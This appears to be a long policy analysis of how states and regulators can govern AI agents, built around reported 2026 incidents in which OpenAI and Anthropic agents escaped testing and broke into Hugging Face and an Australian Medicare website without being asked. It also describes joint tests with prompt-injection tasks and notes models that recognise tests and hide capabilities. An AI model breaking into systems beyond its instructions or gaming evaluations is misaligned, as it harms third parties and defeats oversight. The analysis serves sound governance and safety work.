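Until August 2026, the European Commission had little power to compel AI companies to cooperate. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that regulators depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. Since 2 August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself, which may include access to source code, and can fine a company that refuses.

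The office acted quickly, and by late August it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' intrusions, including whether these had affected organisations based in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

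### Does the research exemption cover an escaped agent?

The intrusions happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the office would not police testing as such, but the law becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the interviews, adds that the Commission compares such a model to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

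Scannell's reading fits the act's text better. The act's duties depend largely on whether a company has placed a model on the market, which means supplying it commercially, and an intrusion doesn't supply a model to anyone. The exemption has an exception for testing "in real world conditions", but the act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental break-in.

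The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy. The exemption exists so that companies can experiment without paperwork when outsiders are not at risk, and that reason no longer applies when an agent enters someone else's servers. Bloomberg's sources suggested another basis, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This might work where the company already sells closely related models in the EU. If the Commission loses, the law will do little to regulate an agent before its developer sells it, because it applies through the market. The 2026 intrusions happened before that point.

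### What have American authorities done?

American authorities have much more direct power over these companies. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported on 4 August that fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the Hugging Face intrusion. The company had disclosed the intrusion two weeks before the report. The police in D would have needed a treaty request to have the material preserved.

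The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in the autumn that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands on 14 October for documents about safety incidents. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices that harm people abroad if important conduct took place in the United States, and the law mentions restitution for foreign victims. That provision gives foreigners no right to make the FTC act, and it expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

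California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face incident "entirely foreseeable" and wants the court to impose civil penalties and order changes to the company's practices, according to Holtzclaw's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). In its complaint, the state blames a company culture that puts growth and rapid development first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

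A non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued in September, and its case will test several of the doctrines about intent and autonomy. It alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" caused the access, or was wilfully blind to it, because the company had disabled safeguards and given its agents tasks they could not solve as intended. It also relies on California's ban on blaming the AI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

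The group suing OpenAI was not the victim of the hack. It seeks an injunction and bases its claim partly on the work and resources it diverted to respond to the incident (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The court may decide that this basis is too indirect. If the group wins, an injunction on how OpenAI tests its agents in California would also protect people in Australia without their having to sue.

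### What can Australia do?

Australia's computer crime laws can apply to conduct abroad that has results in Australia, so jurisdiction is not the main problem in the Medicare breach. The larger problem is that the basic offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Asked in November whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

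His government has since accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to find a person who intended the intrusion. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

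Some existing law may apply. Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said that AI companies calling for new rules "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already", as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Her point is strongest for incidents that expose personal information, though the Medicare breach apparently did not expose any.

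The Australian government can also make its approval of companies' investments depend on their behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic each had a partnership for a large Australian data centre that was awaiting official approval when the breach became public. This gives Australia some of the influence it lacks as a market of 27 million people. But the Trump administration had already objected to Australian rules on social media and news, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that experts expected AI laws to strain relations further.

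### Can large markets and home states do most of the work?

These cases suggest that governments can police most cross-border AI harm without new treaties. American and Chinese institutions produced 88% of the notable models of 2025, so two governments have direct power over most leading developers. They can seize records, question staff and order changes to a test before it harms anyone. The EU can add pressure because few large companies want to lose its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the European Commission about their agents' intrusions before the public knew, according to an article carried by Euronext, although the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect.

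National enforcement is also faster. Countries began discussing a worldwide convention on judgments in 1992, and the Hague convention came into force 31 years later, whereas California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face intrusion. A safeguard that a company adopts because of one strong regulator often protects everyone, since running one safe testing system may be cheaper than running a different one for each country.

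The argument works best for large companies with a lot to lose. It applies less well to Clearview AI, an American firm that built a facial recognition database from photos on the internet. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million between 2022 and 2024. Clearview had no office in the EU and disputed the regulators' authority, and the Dutch regulator observed that earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct. American courts traditionally refuse to collect other countries' fines. Regulators in a big market can therefore keep a company out, or punish one that has assets there, but they may be unable to stop one that is willing to stay out of the market. They have even less chance of stopping an anonymous person running an open-weight model.

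Home states can act against a company like Clearview, but they may have little reason to if the victims are abroad. The American cases so far are a weak test of this because the lawsuits concern Hugging Face, an American company with American customers. An FTC case over the Medicare breach would be a better test, as would a Chinese prosecution over an agent that had harmed only foreigners. The home state may even side with the company, which Australia has reason to fear. International rules may not solve this either. The Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* warns that weak enforcement, unclear liability and conflicting national frameworks could undermine global governance.

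Large markets and home states can therefore probably provide most of the pressure needed to make big developers more careful. They are much less useful for compensating victims. Penalties in California or Brussels go to public funds, so the warehouse owner in D would still need to sue. A published finding against the developer might help to prove fault, but the overwritten orders would still not count as tangible property under the Hague convention. Countries could agree to correct that omission without writing a treaty about AI.

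## When is a state responsible for harm abroad?

A state can also be responsible for harm that an AI agent does in another country. Under international law, a state is responsible when conduct that counts as its own breaks one of its international obligations. The agent's conduct can count as the state's own if the state ran or directed the agent (attribution). If someone else ran the agent, the state can still be responsible for doing too little about it (a failure of due diligence).

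The International Law Commission (2001), a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the general rules in 59 articles. Many of the articles reflect customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law, but the articles themselves are not a treaty. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) lists 154 cases up to January 2010 in which international courts and similar bodies referred to the articles or their commentary.

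### When is an agent's action the act of a state?

Suppose the health ministry in country A wants to compare medicine prices, and an AI agent doing the research breaks into a server at country D's health ministry without being told to. Whether the break-in counts as A's act depends mainly on who ran the agent.

If A's ministry ran the software, A is probably responsible for the intrusion. The conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, and organs include courts, police forces and town councils as well as ministries. This holds even when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it is acting in an official capacity. The commission wrote that rule with human officials in mind, but it should still apply when a ministry uses software.

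Partnership on AI staff write in Just Security that agents' actions "are not directly attributable to a state", and that states usually answer for foreseeable harm. This is right about a private company's agents. With a ministry's own agent, unpredictability matters less to attribution than to whether A broke an obligation, since it is unsettled whether an accidental intrusion violates another state's sovereignty. A could also plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made compliance impossible. But a state cannot use this defence if it helped cause the situation or accepted the risk, and A's ministry chose to connect the agent to the internet.

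Responsibility is harder to establish when the agent belongs to a contractor. If A's law gives a company public powers, such as deciding visa applications, A is responsible for what the company does in that role, even when the company exceeds its authority. But comparing prices is not a public power, so D would have to show that the contractor was acting on A's instructions, or under its direction or control, when the agent broke in. A state that gives a contractor lawful instructions is not generally responsible if the contractor carries them out unlawfully. A can therefore reduce its legal exposure by hiring a company to do what its ministry would otherwise do, even though D suffers the same damage.

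The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, set a high standard for control in 1986. The United States had financed and supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for all the contras' abuses, because there was no proof that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. An appeals chamber of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal later accepted a looser standard, "overall control", for an organised armed force, although it was deciding a different question. Under either test, A would not be responsible for an AI company's agent just because it subsidised the company or bought its products.

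| Who ran the agent? | Is the unplanned break-in A's act? |
|---|---|
| A's ministry | Probably, even if the agent went against instructions |
| A contractor using public powers | Probably, if the agent was doing that public work |
| Any other contractor | Only if A ordered the break-in or controlled the operation |
| A company acting for itself | No, unless A later adopts the break-in as its own |

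To adopt conduct as its own, a state must do more than fail to condemn it. In 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation and kept it going. The ICJ held that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. A government that publicly defended an AI agent's break-in and kept the stolen data might similarly risk being held responsible for the break-in.

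### From smelter fumes to the climate

If A had nothing to do with the agent, D would have to argue that A failed to exercise due diligence. That duty comes largely from cases about pollution and mines.

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a private smelter in Trail, Canada, drifted over the border and damaged farms and forests in the American state of Washington. The two governments agreed to arbitration. In 1941, the tribunal declared that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, where there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also set rules for operating the smelter.

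The Corfu Channel case added a test of knowledge. Two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them because it had watched the channel so closely. Albania had warned nobody. In 1949, the court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". It let Britain rely on indirect evidence because a victim usually cannot investigate inside another country. D would have the same difficulty proving what A's officials knew about an agent.

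In the Pulp Mills case, decided in 2010, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised mills on a river they shared. The ICJ held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant environmental damage in another state, which includes enforcing its rules on private companies. It found that Uruguay had failed to notify and consult Argentina properly, but did not find that the operating mill had caused unlawful pollution.

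In July 2025, the ICJ said in an advisory opinion that the duty covers harm to the climate. It said that a state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, and that what the duty requires depends partly on the state's capabilities and the available science. Advisory opinions don't bind states, and this one was about the environment, so it doesn't settle anything about AI.

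These cases involve two different duties. Under Corfu Channel, a state must act when it knows that someone is using its territory to violate another state's rights. The environmental duty starts earlier, when a lawful activity creates a risk. A company testing an agent is more like the smelter than the mines, so the environmental duty would help D more. Costa Rica argued in 2023 that this duty also covers non-physical harm done through computers. However, *Due diligence*, a page of governments' positions collected by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, takes the view that due diligence online does not include a duty of prevention.

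### What would a state have to do?

Governments that accept a duty online agree on much of its content. It is a duty to make reasonable efforts, so a state that tries properly and fails has not broken it. They disagree more about the details:

- **Knowledge.** Norway says that a state is also responsible if it should have known, which is likelier when an attacker uses well-known malware than when the method is new. New Zealand would require actual knowledge if the duty applies at all. Controlling the territory does not prove knowledge, and several governments reject any duty to monitor all online activity.
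- **Capacity.** The African Union asks for what is feasible with a state's resources. Canada would not expect a state with limited technical capabilities to act on an attack it had failed to detect, but would expect a response once it knew.
- **Seriousness.** Denmark requires significant harm, not merely inconvenience or minor disruption. The Czech Republic includes serious non-physical harm, such as interference with hospitals. Two weeks of lost orders at one warehouse would probably fall short.
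- **Reasonable steps.** Austria says that a state must at least inform the victim state. Italy thinks it should share information, but sees no general obligation to do so.

The United States would find it hard to deny that it has the capacity to act. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) cite the June export order on Anthropic's models as evidence that a government can abruptly change who has access to them. A government can do much less about an anonymous user of an open-weight model on its territory, though it may be able to have a server shut down. The Netherlands says it could ask another country for such a shutdown without first establishing whether a state was behind an attack.

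### Does the duty apply online?

In 2015, a group of governmental experts at the UN agreed on a voluntary norm that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. Whether the norm is also a legal obligation is one of the main points of contention among states, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023).

CCDCOE counts Australia, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands among the states that consider the duty binding. The African Union, which has 55 members, took the same position in 2024. Israel and the United Kingdom say no such rule has yet formed for cyberspace. New Zealand is "not yet convinced", and Canada is still studying the question. China says no state shall knowingly allow the use of its territory for online activities that undermine "national security or interests", a phrase that could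 cover far more than violations of another state's rights.

The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed for a general obligation. But it added that a state "must take reasonable steps" once someone notifies it of harmful activity coming from its territory. It did not explain the basis for this requirement. A victim government should formally notify the developer's home government as well as the developer, because even the United States accepts that a state has to act once notified.

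Estonia's main argument for the duty is that victims would otherwise be defenceless whenever they could not prove that a state was behind an attack. Israel replies that governments should be careful about borrowing rules from environmental law, because a state can usually supervise a polluting power plant, but cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. The largest AI developers are fairly similar to power plants, since they are few, well known and dependent on big data centres, so Israel's argument is weaker for them. It is much stronger for people running downloaded models at home.

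Coco and de Souza Dias, in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, describe a patchwork of protective obligations that states have in cyberspace. They criticise the assumption that states have no duty of care there without a special rule for cyberspace. If they are right, a government that rejects such a rule may still have duties under older rules, including human rights law.

### Do governments owe human rights duties to people abroad?

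Human rights treaties require states to respect people's rights and to protect those rights from others, including companies. A government's duty to protect privacy can therefore apply when an agent leaks medical records, even if the government had nothing to do with the agent. Staff at the Partnership on AI argue in Just Security that states must prevent such harm within their borders and "arguably" beyond them.

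Courts and governments disagree about when a state owes human rights duties to people outside its borders. In 2017, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted that a state can owe duties to people abroad when it controls the activity that causes them environmental harm. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a case that young people in Portugal had brought against 32 other countries over those countries' emissions, because the young people were not within those countries' jurisdiction. The United States has long maintained that its obligations under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights do not apply outside its territory.

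The victim's own government has the clearest duty. If an American company's agent had taken Australian patients' records, the patients could have challenged how Australia had protected the records, first in Australian courts and then in a complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee. The Committee can find a violation but cannot enforce its view. The patients could not have complained to it about the United States, which has not accepted the Committee's complaints procedure.

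International law generally does not bind companies directly. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on them to carry out due diligence by checking for and reducing the harm their own business does to people's rights. Partnership on AI argues that companies benefit from following global standards and from calling out unlawful behaviour by governments. That may be true, but a company that ignores this advice breaks no international rule. The organisation's staff also want the UN to appoint a special rapporteur, an independent expert, to clarify how human rights law applies to AI agents.

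### Was the United States responsible for the Medicare breach?

The United States is probably not responsible for the OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health department website. The breach can't be attributed to it because OpenAI is a private company, and nothing public suggests that the American government ordered or controlled the agent's research. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Prime Minister Albanese assumed that the agent was studying medical spending for commercial reasons. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent "wasn't asked to" carry out the intrusion. OpenAI has sold services to American agencies, but that does not make everything it does an act of the state.

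A due diligence claim has several weaknesses.

| Question | The Medicare facts | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the US government know? | There is no public evidence that it did | A warning reached officials while the agent was active |
| Could it have stopped the agent? | The break-in took place within about an hour | The agent stayed in the system for days |
| Was the harm serious? | The agent reached aggregated data, which Marles called "not particularly sensitive" | It took patient records or stopped payments |
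| Did the government fail to act? | The intrusion was over before OpenAI itself seems to have noticed | Officials ignored a request for help |

All these changes would matter together, since a warning about a trivial intrusion might not be enough. Australia would also have to show that the break-in violated its rights as a state. France treats a state's cyberattack on French systems as a breach of sovereignty, while Britain doubts that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. The claim would probably fail even under Australia's own 2020 position, which expects a state to take reasonable steps if it knows of a wrongful act and can end it.

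Australia's best argument would be that the United States should have made companies contain their agents during tests. By June 2026, American officials had reason to know about the danger. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that in April, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Pulp Mills and the climate opinion support finding a state at fault for failing to regulate a private company. But Australia would have to persuade a court to extend an environmental duty to computer intrusions, and the damage would still be slight.

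The United States would find it harder to excuse a similar breach today. State attorneys general have known what escaped agents can do since the Hugging Face intrusion. The organs of an American state count as organs of the United States, so a court might take the attorneys general's knowledge into account. The United States could still defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable steps since the intrusion.

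### Who could bring a claim?

If the United States were responsible, it would have to end any continuing breach and make reparation. But Australia would have difficulty finding a court to hear its claim. The ICJ hears cases only between states, and both must have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in 1985, so Australia would need either a new agreement with it or an existing treaty that covered the dispute and let the court hear it.

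The earlier cases all depended on such consent. Canada agreed to arbitrate over the smelter, the ICJ treated a letter from Albania as accepting its jurisdiction, and Argentina and Uruguay had a river treaty that let either go to the court. The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves the parties to settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means they choose. Even a state that wins its case may wait decades for compensation. In 1949 the ICJ ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000, but the two countries did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

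The warehouse owner in D could not go to the ICJ. The International Law Commission accepts that a state's responsibility can have consequences for private persons, but its articles do not provide a court where they can bring claims. If the owner sued A's government in D, state immunity would usually block the claim. D's government could take up the case, normally after the owner had tried the courts of the state D blamed, but it could also decline in order to protect its relations with A.

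Australia could put pressure on the United States without going to court. The UN Security Council would be little use, because the United States has a veto there. Australia could take countermeasures, which are proportionate steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation until the other state complies. But if the United States had not in fact broken the law, the countermeasures would be unlawful. Australia would also be acting against its most important military ally.

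Governments could clarify the law without American consent by asking the ICJ for an advisory opinion on AI agents. The court's climate opinion began with a campaign by Pacific law students, which Vanuatu's government took to the UN General Assembly. A majority there could ask whether states must supervise companies whose agents can break into foreign computers. The opinion would not be binding or compensate anyone, but it could make it harder for governments to deny that this duty exists.

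## How can countries identify risks together?

Governments that accept a duty to prevent harm from their territory disagree about whether it applies only when a state knows of a danger or also when it should have known. Under the second standard, a shared scientific assessment makes ignorance a weaker excuse. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said "We can no longer say we did not know" on 1 July 2026, when UN scientists published their first assessment of AI (UN News, *‘The science is here’*). He was making a political point, but a victim state might cite the assessment to argue that another government should have known what AI agents can do.

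Few governments can study the leading models alone, because two countries have most of the computing power and nearly all the leading developers. Countries have tried three ways of working together. In a scientific assessment, experts collect the published research and judge how strong it is. In joint testing, institutes from several countries give the same models the same tasks and compare the results. A shared research agenda lists questions that nobody can answer yet, so that governments and companies can fund work on them.

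### Two scientific assessments

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to three-year terms. They include two people from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. All serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. They first met in March and wrote their preliminary report in three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The panel can publish shorter briefs between reports.

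The other assessment began with the Bletchley summit, where governments asked for a shared account of the science. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026.

| | UN panel | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A 2025 General Assembly resolution, limited to non-military AI | The 2023 Bletchley summit |
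| Subject | Benefits and risks, from health and jobs to human rights | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI |
| Authors | The 40 members | More than 30 writers, led by Bengio |
| Governments' part | The General Assembly appoints the members | Over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| Final say on the text | The panel | The writers and Bengio |
| Support | UN staff, with money or help from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec |

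The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists China, India and Kenya among the countries that nominated advisers, but not the United States. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered. A health ministry worried about foreign cancer-detection software would therefore learn more from the UN panel, while one worried about hacking could use either source.

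### What the scientists found about agents

The UN's scientists call agents a "step change" for governance. They argue that existing institutions oversee models that do not change and software that a person supervises, so those institutions do not fit agents, which can cause harm "without an identifiable human in the loop". They find no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some do not. An inspector cannot yet measure human oversight, because there are no concrete expectations about when a person must be able to intervene or whether an agent's actions must be reversible. Testing agents one at a time also cannot reveal what happens when several interact.

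The panel is also concerned about agents that help build AI. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The panel treats these results as a minimum because models have improved since the test. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which could speed up progress and make later systems harder to control.

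The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but it comes close when it calls for liability, oversight and incident-reporting rules that deal with attribution and operational control. It does not propose who should be accountable for an agent's actions, so the warehouse owner in country D could use the report to show that the problem is real, but not to decide whom to sue.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, was calmer in tone. It warned that people have less chance to step in before an agent's failure causes harm, and that current techniques do not make AI reliable enough for many high-stakes uses. But it judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

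OpenAI did not know for at least a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it could shut them down once it found out. Under the February definition, this was not loss of control, though many regulators would probably call it that. Countries that want to count such cases together will first have to agree on what "loss of control" means.

### The evidence dilemma

Both assessments describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects, so by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. But a government that acts early may entrench a rule that does not work.

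According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers research published before December 2025, agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The UN's scientists cite a study in which the length of tasks agents could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length grows three- to eightfold in a year, so an annual report is out of date well before the next one. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

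An example shows why testing can help. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of agent is dangerous, in which case it will do $100 million of damage. A rule that costs $10 million would prevent all of the damage. A test costs $1 million, and the government will adopt the rule only if the test finds a danger.

| Choice | Expected cost in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Wait and see | 20% × 100 = 20 |
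| Adopt the rule now | 10 |
| Use a perfect test first | 1 + 20% × 10 = 3 |
| Use a test that misses half of all dangerous agents | 1 + 10% × 10 + 10% × 100 = 12 |

A good test is easily the best choice, and ten countries that shared it would pay only $100,000 each. But a government with a bad test is worse off than one that adopts the rule without testing, because it trusts the test and doesn't adopt the rule. The UN's scientists give several reasons a test might be bad, including that models may have memorised the answers during training, or may recognise that they are being tested and hide what they can do.

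Some evidence is missing because companies have not published it. By the time the panel released its report on 1 July, an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare website, and the company's staff had dismissed the June alarm about the hacking test. None of this was public, so the panel, which relies on existing research, could not have considered it. A duty to report incidents would have helped more here than faster research.

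Governments can also save time by deciding in advance how they will respond. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw mentions "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises a specific safeguard if a test finds a specific dangerous capability. The two sides can then argue about the response while they wait for the evidence.

### How do countries test agents together?

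Government AI institutes set up a network for joint testing in November 2024. It has ten members, not including China. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out the word "safety". The US standards agency NIST (2026) wrote in February that its AI centre would keep advocating for American interests in the network, as well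 as for rigorous measurement.

The network has published three joint tests. The first took place around its San Francisco meeting in November 2024. The second examined how well models' safeguards work in different languages, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented it in Paris. The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) gives the full results, with separate chapters on nine languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili.

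The third test, in July 2025, examined agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from every member except the United States. Britain led the work on cyberattacks, and Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

For the fraud and leakage part, the institutes took most of the tasks from public collections and rewrote many of them so that the agent had to act, for example by changing "How can I do this?" to "Do this for me." Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. The institutes then translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, which gave 156 tasks in each of nine languages.

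The tasks tested three situations:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- The user makes an innocent request, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. The agent should ignore the instruction.
- The user makes an innocent request that is risky or unclear, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent should leave the password out or ask the user.

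Singapore ran the tasks on two agents, using simulated tools so that a mistake could not hurt anyone. People who knew each language then marked every run as a pass or a fail, looking at the agent's steps as well as its final answer. Two other AI models judged the same runs so that the institutes could compare the models' marks with the human ones.

| | Larger closed model | Smaller open-weight model |
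|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 46% | 23% |
| Lowest and highest pass rate, by language | 33% and 57% | 14% and 35% |

In the earlier test of ordinary conversation, the best pass rates reached about 99%. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the size of the drop means little, but Seah and colleagues think the drop suggests that agents are harder to make safe. Results were slightly better in English overall, though only with the larger model.

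The AI judges disagreed with the people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. One task asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed it as harmless. This matters outside the test because developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, as with the AI grader in OpenAI's hospital data case.

### How much do the scores reveal?

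An agent could fail by refusing an innocent request or being unable to use its tools, as well as by doing something dangerous, so a pass rate of 23% does not mean that the agent acted dangerously 77% of the time. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks went wrong in the execution. Agents also sometimes passed without resisting a hidden instruction, because they copied it as ordinary text without recognising it as an instruction.

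With only 156 tasks and one run of each, chance alone could move a score near 46% by about 8 percentage points either way. The gap between the best and worst languages is larger than that, but uneven translation may explain part of it. In a few runs, the agents seemed to notice that the situation was artificial. One, for example, invented a false identity for an official application while advising the user to use such simulations ethically.

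Seah and colleagues say they wanted to improve testing methods more than to measure particular models, and they do not name the models. That probably made cooperation easier, but it means a ministry cannot use the results to choose a product.

The fraud and leakage tasks also leave out the main problem in the 2026 incidents, where an agent breaks into a stranger's computer to fulfil an innocent request. The closest tasks involve risky or unclear requests, but the danger in those is that the agent will reveal its own user's information.

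Singapore and South Korea later ran a more realistic test of data leaks in routine office work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* explains that researchers had paid more attention to deliberate attacks than to such everyday mistakes. Agents often leaked data because they misunderstood the context or made up details, according to BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*. Some skipped steps or wrongly assumed that an action had worked.

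### Who controls a joint test?

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each institute did in the three joint tests. They found that the institutes leading a test also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from marking answers to designing tasks, but they found no record of it running a model. They concluded that taking part in a test does not by itself give a country any authority over that test.

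Kenyan staff are named authors of the report on agents, and Kenya may also have done undocumented work. But suppose Kenya wants to test whether a new version of an agent still helps with fraud in Kiswahili. It has the tasks and the language experts, but it would also need access to the model, computing power and money. If it depends on others for those, they can decide whether the test happens. Adan and colleagues saw the same pattern in 12 African projects from 2022 to 2025. Projects that designed their own tests without controlling these resources achieved at most partial independence.

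The network is now trying to make members' own tests easier to compare. In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agree on eight principles, including that tests should have clear objectives, be repeatable by others, and account for different languages and cultures. The members completed their first guidance document by July 2026, when they met in Seoul, and planned to focus on agents next.

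Countries have not settled how much to publish. AISI says that Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold some details, such as test questions about weapons. Publishing these could help attackers, and developers might accidentally train models on them, which would spoil the test.

### A shared research agenda

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. Chinese researchers played a large part, which partly makes up for China's absence from the network of institutes. The list of contributors includes nobody from the US government.

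The document's contributors took part as individuals, so it does not commit their employers or governments to anything. It has no signatories, though the word "consensus" may suggest a signed agreement.

The document calls three research priorities "critical" without ranking them. It lists misuse first, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse images. The second is the safety of open-weight models, which it estimates are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. The third is finding ways to test and control AI systems that resist oversight, for example by behaving differently when they recognise a test.

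Rival companies and countries can agree on such a list because safety research often gives competitors little advantage. If a Chinese laboratory finds a better way to confine an agent to a test environment, an American company can use it, and people in both countries are safer. The contributors' priorities for agents include this kind of confinement, live monitoring, and ways to trace an agent's actions. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving them only the access they need. It finds that some practices are more mature than others, and that systems of several agents still need much research.

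However, the contributors observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. OpenAI did not need a scientific breakthrough to stop its hacking test after the June alarm. A research agenda can help developers who do not know how to make an agent safe, but it does little about developers who know how and still don't do it.

### Can scientists assess models they have not seen?

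The agent that broke into the Medicare website used an internal model, and an assessment based on published research can miss such a model completely. The UN's scientists acknowledge this problem and want standardised independent assessment, similar to what exists for medicines and aircraft, but they have no mandate to demand access.

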